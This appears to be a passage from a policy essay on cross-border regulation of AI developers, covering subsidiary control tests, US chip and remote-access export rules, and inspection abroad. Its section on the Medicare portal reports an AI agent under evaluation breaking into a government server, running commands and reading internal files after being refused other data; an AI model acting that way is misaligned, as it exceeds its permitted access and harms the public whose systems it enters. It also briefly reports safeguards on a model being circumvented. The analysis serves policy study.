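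Share ownership can be a misleading guide to who controls an AI developer, because some developers have unusual structures. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept only about 26% of the shares but retained the right to appoint the company's directors. A test based only on majority ownership would have treated the company as having no parent.

The power to direct is a better description of what matters. The Iran regulations cover anyone who holds a majority of board seats or "otherwise controls the actions, policies, or personnel decisions" of the company. The EU's list of signs includes a right to use the company's assets and a right to exercise "dominant influence". For an AI laboratory, the useful evidence would be who approves training runs, who pays for the computers and who can dismiss the head of research. The drawback is uncertainty. Two lawyers could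 read the same shareholders' agreement and disagree, and a group could write its agreements to look looser than they are. (California's SB 53 also defines affiliates by control, but only to measure a developer's size, and export controls often look at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.)

A third possibility is to place duties on whoever holds the model's weights. The duties would then follow the dangerous object, so they would also cover a partner company in which the developer owns no shares. This approach suits duties to guard a model or switch it off. It doesn't work before training, when there are no weights, and it becomes confusing when several companies have copies, when a cloud operator stores an encrypted copy it can't read, or when the developer has published the weights and anyone can have a copy.

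The EU rule on intellectual property shows the limits of relying on a model's weights. A parent can withdraw a subsidiary's licence to use a model, but it cannot take back weights that the subsidiary has already copied. The parent keeps practical control only if it runs the model on its own computers or keeps the encryption keys.

### A joint venture with a 49% stake

Suppose Castor, the fictional developer from country A, forms a joint venture called Pollux in country F. Castor owns 49% and an investment fund from F owns 51%. The fund appoints four of the seven directors and Castor the other three. Castor also chooses the chief scientist, supplies 60 of the 100 researchers and provides an existing model for Pollux to build on. Under the shareholders' agreement, Pollux needs Castor's consent for any training run that costs more than $50 million.

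| Test | Does Castor control Pollux? |
|---|---|
| Majority ownership, as in the FATF standard | No |
| Half the equity or a board majority, as in the Iran rules | No |
| Control of actions, policies or personnel, also in the Iran rules | Probably |
| The four factors in Title VII | Probably, if the two companies also share managers |
| Holding the weights | Yes, for any model that stays on Castor's computers. Pollux also holds any copy it receives |

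Under the Iran rules, a company can count as owning another without holding most of its votes, because the rules count equity "by vote or value". Suppose Pollux's ordinary shares are worth $2 billion, so Castor's 49% is worth $980 million. If Castor puts in another $300 million for non-voting shares, it will hold $1.28 billion of the $2.3 billion in equity, or about 56%. Castor would then own Pollux for the purposes of the rules, even though the fund could still outvote it.

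Castor's veto matters more for safety than either percentage, because Castor can refuse its consent until Pollux agrees to test the model, which is all a testing duty requires. Some lawyers would say Castor lacks control because the veto does not let it order a training run. But a safety law should count a power to block training as control, at least for the runs the power covers. The law could fairly leave out an investor with 5% and no veto.

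### Binding the subsidiary or binding the parent

Country A could order Pollux to test its models, or order Castor to make sure that Pollux does. An order to Pollux makes it clearer who has to do the work, and it binds the managers who run the laboratory. But it is also more likely to be rejected for the reason Sensor was given in 1982, that the company is foreign and the home state has no authority to regulate it. If Pollux has no money or staff in A, A will need F's help to collect a fine.

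An order to Castor is easier to defend and enforce, because Castor and many of its assets belong to A. It also allows a larger penalty. Suppose the maximum fine is 10% of annual revenue, and Pollux earns $200 million a year while Castor earns $8 billion. Pollux could be fined at most $20 million, of which Castor would indirectly bear $9.8 million through its shares. If testing and the resulting delay cost $30 million, both of Pollux's owners would save money by ignoring the law. A fine on Castor could reach $800 million.

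That would be harsh if the fund had outvoted Castor or hidden the training run from it. The EU's approach deals with this by basing the judgment on what the parent could have done. Castor could have used its veto, recalled its researchers or cut off access to its model, so it would have little excuse for a large run that it knew about. It would have a much better excuse for a run below $50 million that nobody told it about, unless it had failed to monitor Pollux.

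Under a "best efforts" duty, a company can send out newsletters, hold training sessions and claim to have tried. McCann FitzGerald lists both among the measures that the Commission recommends. A safety law can limit this problem by naming the most important steps. It could forbid a parent company to supply money, staff, computing power or weights for a large training run unless the subsidiary has agreed to the tests and will share the results. This borrows the idea behind the American ban on facilitation, but it requires head office to ask questions instead of rewarding it for staying uninvolved.

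Such a rule suits a subsidiary that depends on its parent, as most frontier laboratories inside a larger group probably do. It would be less effective for a subsidiary with its own revenue, researchers and computers. The home state would need to bind that subsidiary directly as well, and could copy the Iran rules by making the parent pay if the subsidiary disobeys.

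## Should duties follow computing power located abroad?

A developer can train a model abroad without a subsidiary by renting computers from an unrelated company. But most of the world's AI data centres depend on American chips, and the United States regulates those chips long after they leave the country. Since November 2026, its rules have also limited whom a foreign data centre may rent these chips to. The rules are meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals, but they are also the main working example of a law that follows computing power across borders.

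### How American export law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Its rules follow the item, so they can apply to whoever holds it. A company may need a licence to export an advanced chip from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. Lawyers writing on Mondaq warn that a foreign data centre can break the rules just by buying chips that it knows someone exported without a licence. Civil fines can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. BIS can also cut a violator off from American goods, which would probably hurt a data centre more than a fine.

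Many of these chips have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so the rule covers almost every powerful AI chip. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them.

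In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Under the same rules, a company anywhere in the world needs a licence if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing needs one even for chips that will stay in Singapore. A group can't get round this by registering a new company, though it could try moving its headquarters, as Manus did.

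As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power sold as a service, so renting chips abroad still appeared legal. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the seller does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Eighteen allies would have had almost free access, and countries under arms embargoes would have had none. The rest, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had national caps, with additional allowances for approved data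 centre companies. A company with the broadest approval would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The Diffusion Rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that a model trained abroad came under American export law if the data centre used controlled chips. A Polish company that trained such a model in Warsaw on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil, solely because of the chips. However, the company would not have had to test the model before using it at home.

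After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the control on model weights was also repealed.

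### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication on 19 November. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, a lot of computing power to a company restricted under the 2023 headquarters test. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it does not concern the superintelligence that the British and American bills would ban.

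The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the limit is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar TechCrunch estimate of 750. The newer GB300 does about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 60,000 and the limit is about 200 chips. Tencent reportedly rents a cluster of 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, which is about 30 times the limit.

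This is very little computing power by frontier standards. At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would need more than a year to train a model with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The new limit is also less than half of the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several sites. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Norway and 500 in Japan, and the two sites share work over a network, they count as "linked data centers" and the total is about 15.8 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether an operator must also add together the capacity it rents to separate Chinese customers.

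The rule also covers chips already in place, because BIS treats a new, restricted use as a "transfer" within the country even if nobody moves the chip. For example, a Norwegian data centre that lawfully bought 1,000 H100s for a local bank would now need a licence before renting them to a developer from Beijing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that anyone who supplies chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement.

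Operators may have to look beyond their own customers, because the rule covers a customer from another country that trains a model for a restricted company, helps to train one, or merely provides one. If the data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Computing used only to rank or recommend commercial products and content is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

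Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must get a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule also doesn't explain what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending at the deadline. BIS promises to consider each application on its merits.

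A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to reach restricted buyers, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. The provision excludes recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided BIS receives monthly reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must file these reports, but Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) say the supplier must. The exclusion does not apply to the first provision, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese developer.

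| Case | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American cloud company sends 10,000 H100s to its own site in Malaysia, for American customers | No, but BIS must get monthly reports |
| A Malaysian company buys the same chips for local customers | Yes |
| A Norwegian site starts renting 1,000 of its H100s to a Beijing developer | Yes |
| The same site rents 20,000 H100s to a French developer that serves no restricted company and never tests its models | No |

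The last case shows why the rule is not a safety duty. It controls who gets computing power but does not restrict what they train with it. An American developer could train a model in Norway, however dangerous, without having to give BIS any test results.

### A stalled bill and a threatened tax

BIS may have gone further than Congress allowed. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreigners' access to chips through cloud services. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not approved it by 22 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

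WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. A data centre challenging the rule could cite that lobbying against BIS. BIS would probably reply that it is regulating how people use American hardware, not the sale of a service. A challenge would also be difficult because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

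BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already banned some of this renting, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and many operators had relied on the agency's own advice about computing services.

Other bills would make chips easier to track. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in 2026, would have BIS require location tracking for exported chips. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has already indicated it won't sell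 to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

The day after the rule took effect, President Trump suggested a far more drastic measure, telling reporters, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then said that they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump named a project in Finland as one he would stop and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials. Only Congress can impose taxes, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes. A week later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still found it unclear how the remarks might become policy.

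The idea fits badly with the rule published the day before, which makes it easier for American companies than for their rivals to get chips in Malaysia. It would also be awkward at home, where voters had backed limits on data centres in 53 of 54 recent local ballots. The effect on AI safety would be mixed. More training would take place on American soil, where the United States has full authority. But American companies run many of the largest AI data centres abroad, and if other companies took their place, the US government would have less say over those sites.

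### When access to a model became an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company on 12 June that it needed a licence before it gave either model to any "foreign person", "wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* quotes the letter, which gave no reason. The restriction also covered foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

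Anthropic believed that the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and called the response disproportionate. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another, single-source account that officials feared a group linked to China had used Mythos. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

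Lawyers in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) say it is novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a model's weights can stay in the United States while people everywhere use it. Hoefer thinks the rules fit such a service awkwardly because their drafters had in mind one party sending an identifiable thing to another.

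If access counts as an export, the location of the computers matters much less. The United States could control a foreigner's use of an American model whether the model ran in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The June order came closer to a safety duty than the chip rule does, because worries about the models' safeguards seem to have prompted it. But it applied to one company and set no published standard that others could follow. It also did not cover a dangerous model that only American staff used.

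### Chip, operator or developer?

A government could attach a safety duty to computing abroad by making it a condition of supplying the chips, by placing it on the operator that rents them out, or by placing it on the developer that trains the model. To see how these options differ, suppose a safety law applies to training runs above 10^26 operations. Castor, the fictional developer from country A, plans a run of 1.6 × 10^26. It rents 20,000 H100s from an operator in C and 20,000 from another in G, and splits the training equally between them. At 40% of the chips' top speed, each half takes about 117 days.

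Castor could run the two sites as one system. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, so this is realistic, though slow connections between distant sites make it harder. Castor could also start training in C, then copy the partly trained model to G and continue there.

The United States could license chips only to data centres that refuse to host large training runs without proof of testing. That would cover both of Castor's sites even if A, C and G had no AI law. But the condition would bind the data centre operators, who would have to pass it on to Castor by contract. It would not work at a site with smuggled chips. If the operator in G used Huawei's chips, the United States could claim that its export rules applied, but it would be unlikely to get the operator to obey. Only the few governments with leverage over the chip supply could impose such a condition, so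 Britain or Brazil could not do it alone.

C and G could each require their operators to identify large customers and check that they test their models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. An operator knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but often not what they are computing. In this example each operator would see only 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, so neither would have to act.

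The idea of linked data centres might help if the sites ran together, though separate operators might not know their sites were linked. It probably wouldn't help if Castor copied the model from one site to the other. A lower threshold for operators would be better. At 10^25 operations, each operator would have to report Castor after about 15 days, or before the run started if the law also counted the capacity in the contract. The operators could also ask Castor for the size of the whole run.

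The duty could fall on the developer, Castor, which knows the total, has the model and employs the people who can test it. The duty would then apply once to the full 1.6 × 10^26 operations, however Castor divided them. But this works only if A has such a law and applies it to training abroad. Castor could also lie about the size of the run, and A might have no independent evidence unless it could get the operators' records.

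| Who carries the duty | Two sites run together | C first, then G | Huawei chips in G | No AI law in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip holder, under an American licence | Covered | Covered | Only the half in C, in practice | Covered |
| Operator, above 10^26 at its own site | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Operator, above 10^25 at its own site | Covered if C and G have the law | The same | The same | The same |
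| Developer, under A's law | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |

The main duty should fall on the developer, because only the developer can properly test and fix the model. Data centre operators should have a smaller duty to keep records and report large customers, which would give a regulator something to compare with the developer's own account. This would also burden some customers who are not frontier developers, such as universities and drug companies with large computing projects, but a short report would burden them much less than a full safety test.

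Chip conditions look more like a last resort. They could help if a dangerous project were based in a country with no rules and the developer's home state had none either. But a government that routinely used export licences for safety would give data centres a reason to buy Chinese chips, and other countries might reasonably suspect that the tests were a cover for trade policy. If buyers switched to other chips, the conditions would no longer work even against dangerous projects.

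Whichever party carries the duty, covering foreign sites automatically makes more sense than listing them one by one, which would be too slow, as it would be for subsidiaries. BIS's rule on restricted customers already applies automatically to data centres worldwide, but an official must add a country to BIS's list of five high-risk countries before the list covers it.

### When the host lets foreign law in

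By contrast, some host states have offered to let foreign law govern computers on their soil. The idea began with government data. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state records there, so that its government could keep working after an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg promised not to search or seize the records, much as a state protects a foreign embassy, and such sites became known as data embassies.

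Saudi Arabia has proposed extending this to business. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. An operator would run an extended hub, open to other customers, under the law of a foreign country that had such an agreement. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' content under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government had approved.

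If Castor trained its model in an extended hub governed by A's law, Saudi Arabia could hardly complain that A was interfering in its affairs. But A's parliament would still have to extend its AI law to the hub. A statute limited to data centres "in A" would not cover a building near Riyadh just because Saudi Arabia had agreed that A's law could apply there.

A data embassy is also mainly a promise to leave someone's data alone, but enforcing a safety law often requires inspecting data, including training records and test results. If Saudi Arabia gave up its power to inspect and A did not use its own, the hub would have less supervision than an ordinary data centre. Castor might also choose a hub under the law of whichever country had the weakest AI rules. Saudi Arabia could refuse to approve that country, but it would be competing with its neighbours for the business.

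The agreement between the two governments should therefore specify which safety law applies to training and whether the host can stop a dangerous run. Most host governments would probably insist on some power to protect their own security. Although this could conflict with the immunity that attracts foreign customers, it would be strange for a government to give up the power to switch off a machine that endangered its people.

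### What host states object to

The most basic objection is that a data centre in Malaysia is Malaysia's to regulate. Its government plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, and may not want Washington to decide who can rent the computers. The usual reply is that a seller may attach conditions to its goods, and that nobody has to buy American chips. This argument is stronger for future sales than for chips already in place, because the buyers of those chips agreed to different conditions.

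Host states also have good reason to object to unequal treatment. In the five listed countries, American companies can get chips without a licence while their local competitors need one. BIS can argue that it can trust American companies more because it has more power over them. That is a reasonable basis for a rule against smuggling, but a poor one for exempting anyone from a safety duty, because a badly tested model is equally dangerous whether an American or a Malaysian company owns the data centre.

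Under the November rule, BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in its export system. A government could risk punishment simply by having no law against renting computers to Chinese companies, a business that is lawful in most of the world. A safety law could instead impose a smaller penalty on the company responsible, such as refusing new chips to an operator that had knowingly hidden a dangerous training run.

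Confidentiality is another problem. An operator may have to identify its customers' customers and give that information to an American supplier, which local privacy or banking law could forbid. A safety regulator needs less information, so it could ask only for the names of the few customers above the threshold and let the operator keep its other records in its own country.

Finally, host states worry about depending on a government that can suddenly change its policy. Anthropic's customers in every country lost two models in June because of a letter they had no chance to see or answer. A published duty, with a clear threshold and time to comply, would be less alarming. Some governments will still want Chinese chips or models as a backup.

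Others will accept American conditions in return for supply. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to strict security and reporting requirements for a group of approved users. BIS now presumes that it will approve most chip exports there, and some of the approved users need no licence. A home state could offer a similar bargain for safety by giving easier access to chips to countries that impose their own testing and reporting duties on developers and operators. The host would then enforce its own law, which its courts and companies are more likely to respect than an order from Washington.

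## Who can inspect and enforce when the site is in another country?

A host government with its own safety law can send inspectors. If it has no such law, or doesn't use it, the home state has to find out what is happening at a site its officials are not allowed to enter. Suppose country A requires Castor, the fictional developer, to test its new model before employees start using it. The model is in the rented data centre in country C. Castor reports that the model passed, and A's regulator wants to check.

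### What a regulator can do without leaving home

| What A might do | Does A need C's consent? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine Castor | No | A must first learn that Castor broke the rule |
| Demand records that Castor controls in C | No | C's law may forbid Castor to send them |
| Test the model over a network | Usually not, if Castor gives access | Castor chooses which copy the testers see |
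| Ban Castor's products from A's market | No | Customers in A lose them too |
| Withhold chips | No | Few governments can, and chips already delivered keep working |
| Inspect the data centre | Yes | C may refuse, or agree too late |
| Seize computers or copies of the model | Yes | C's own police or courts would normally have to do it |
| Question staff in C | Yes, if A's officials go there | Castor could bring the staff to A, but they might refuse |

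Governments can often obtain records stored abroad by demanding them from the company that controls them. Under a 2018 American law, for instance, cloud companies that receive a valid warrant must produce data they control even if they store it abroad. But China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, so a company can face penalties whichever government it obeys.

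An AI model is easier to examine remotely than a chemical plant, because testers in A can use a model that runs in C. They need a visit mainly to check that Castor has told them the truth. Someone on site can count the chips, check the locks and find out whether a second, untested copy of the model is running. A could order Castor to hire private auditors, who would enter at the invitation of the site's operator. Some host states object even to that. Swiss law, for example, makes it a crime to do a foreign authority's official work on Swiss soil without permission, and collecting evidence can count as official work.

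Access to a large market can help a regulator obtain a foreign government's consent to inspections. For years China did not let American inspectors fully examine the audit firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would end trading in those companies' shares if the obstruction lasted three years. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors reviewed audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. The threat worked because China wanted its companies to keep their American investors. A government that hosts a foreign developer's data centre may care much less about the developer's sales.

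### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Australia had to investigate from a distance in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, its national health insurance programme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to a portal where researchers look up Medicare statistics. The agent got the server to run its commands, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

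| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
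| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about that delay when he made the breach public. But the government then took another nine days to tell his office, partly because Services Australia had rated the incident low-impact. A legal deadline for developers would have shortened only the first delay. Shortening the second would require a designated authority that reads its messages and knows whom to tell.

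A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised. Kwon also promised immediate notification in future and a review of the company's agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon attributed the delay to OpenAI wanting to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not sent its email. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

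The committee got all this because OpenAI chose to cooperate. An Australian parliamentary summons has little practical force against an executive in San Francisco. The most detailed record came from the Australian government's own files, almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that it tabled on 23 November at a senator's request. Services Australia could compare its server logs with what OpenAI had told it, but Australia seems to have depended largely on OpenAI to learn what else the agents had done. In September ministers mentioned three other websites and said the agents' contact with them looked normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, including the Medicare portal.

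### Which powers did Australia lack?

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so whether the agent broke the law is less settled than the first statement suggests.

Australia's computer offences already cover acts abroad that affect computers in Australia, so territory was probably not the obstacle to prosecution. But the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this when an agent did something OpenAI did not want. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to close this gap so that companies cannot argue that they did not know the computer was "loaded".

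Australia also had no dedicated AI regulator. Its breach-reporting laws mostly place duties on the organisation whose systems or records were breached, and they set no deadline for the company whose software was used in the breach to report it.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The regulator would evaluate models independently, and officials will examine whether to create an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is softer than some headlines suggest, because it says only that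 the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports. The government did not publish the review's findings.

National AI standards are due by the end of 2026, and legislation is due in 2027. Nobody has yet said how soon companies would have to report. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach.

Enforcement will depend largely on which systems the new law covers. The agent ran on an unreleased model, so a duty limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it, but one triggered by unauthorised access to an Australian computer would have. A regulator could put pressure on OpenAI through its staff and customers in the country. The government could also use its power over building projects. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach has increased scrutiny of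 data centre approvals.

Some Australian security agencies would encourage OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia, which they think would give the government "access and influence". Australia's inspectors could then enter the buildings under Australian law. However, both companies want changes to copyright law before they invest in training there.

### Companies that stay out of the market

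A developer with no customers or staff in Australia would have had less reason to send anyone to Sydney. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods for governing AI models in use, such as identifying customers, filtering answers and switching a model off. A single country could use seven of them as its main tools, but none of the seven would reach a foreign provider that does not sell into the country, or a government that runs a model on its own machines.

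This conclusion is partly true by definition, because Ansari's domestic scenario assumes a regulator with no authority outside its territory. The scenario leaves out home states that regulate their own companies' conduct abroad, as the United States does with bribery. The conclusion is still a fair warning for countries without major developers of their own.

With an international agreement, Ansari finds, five methods become main tools. Three of them produce evidence about a model: hardware-backed proof of what software ran, signed records of an agent's actions, and reports of capability tests. This evidence is more useful when several countries trust the same authority to check it. (The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.)

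### How bank supervisors divide the work

Bank regulators have worked on this problem for half a century. They learned most from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main banking companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. No single supervisor was responsible for the whole group, and managers moved losses between its parts. Regulators closed the bank in 1991 after finding massive fraud.

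The following year the Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors, adopted minimum standards for what it calls consolidated supervision. With later additions, the arrangement works like this:

1. The home supervisor oversees the entire group and collects information on it, including from foreign subsidiaries.
2. A bank that wants to open abroad needs permission from both its home supervisor and the host.
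3. The host checks whether the home supervisor is capable of overseeing the group. If not, it can refuse entry or impose restrictions.
4. Once the subsidiary opens, the host supervises it under local law, with its own inspectors.
5. The two supervisors exchange information. For large banks, all the main supervisors meet in a group called a college.
6. The home supervisor can visit the subsidiary after telling the host, which should allow such visits.

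These standards are not a treaty, and they fail if the home supervisor is weak. Iceland's supervisor was mainly responsible for the British branch of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. The branch had taken deposits from about 300,000 savers, and when the bank collapsed in 2008, the British government stepped in to repay them.

For Castor, A would examine the whole group, including the total computing used in a training run and the results of its tests. B would supervise the research staff, and C would inspect the data centre and pass its findings to A. C could also refuse to host large training runs until A had a competent supervisor. At present that condition would exclude most American developers, because federal examination of models is voluntary. A state agency in California would be an odd partner for foreign governments in a matter that involves national security.

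### When a foreign rule can stand in for the home rule

American derivatives regulators use a different method, substituted compliance. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress brought many foreign dealers in these contracts under American rules, although their own countries were writing similar ones. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main regulator, avoids some of the duplication in this way:

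1. A foreign dealer that does enough business with Americans registers with the commission and comes under its rules.
2. The dealer, a trade association or the foreign regulator asks the commission to compare a foreign rule with the American one.
3. The commission considers whether the foreign rule achieves a comparable result, whether the foreign regulator really enforces it, and whether the two regulators have agreed to share information.
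4. If the commission is satisfied, the dealer can obey the foreign rule in place of the American one. Approval can cover some rules and leave out others.
5. The commission can still examine the dealer, and can penalise it under American law if it breaks the foreign rule.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates some other derivatives, requires foreign dealers to certify when they register that it can lawfully see their records and inspect their offices. They must support this with a lawyer's opinion. An AI regulator could ask the same of developers before they sell a model, so that any conflict with the host country's law comes up early. By comparison, the authorised representative that the EU requires gives officials someone in Europe to contact but no right to enter a foreign building.

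### What either arrangement would need for AI

The countries would need comparable duties before they could accept each other's tests. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's for a frontier model. European tests could replace Californian ones for a model above both thresholds, but California would have no required tests of this smaller model for the EU to accept.

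They would also need evaluators who trust each other's work. Regulators can compare two banks' capital from their accounts, but the result of a capability test depends heavily on how hard the testers try. If C's evaluators spent two days with a model that still had its safeguards, A would learn little about what a thief could do with it. Evaluators could build trust by testing the same model separately and comparing results. The Oxford proposal that Britain rely on foreign assurances would need something like this to make those assurances credible.

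Sharing secrets is the hardest requirement to meet. Bank supervisors have legal channels for exchanging confidential information, and a leak usually costs somebody money. But a report on how a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous in itself, and a government might classify it. A could tell C only that the model failed and should stay switched off, or let C's evaluators read the report in A. Close allies might accept either arrangement. Other governments would probably suspect that A was protecting its own companies or holding back theirs.

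### What the US–China channel supplies

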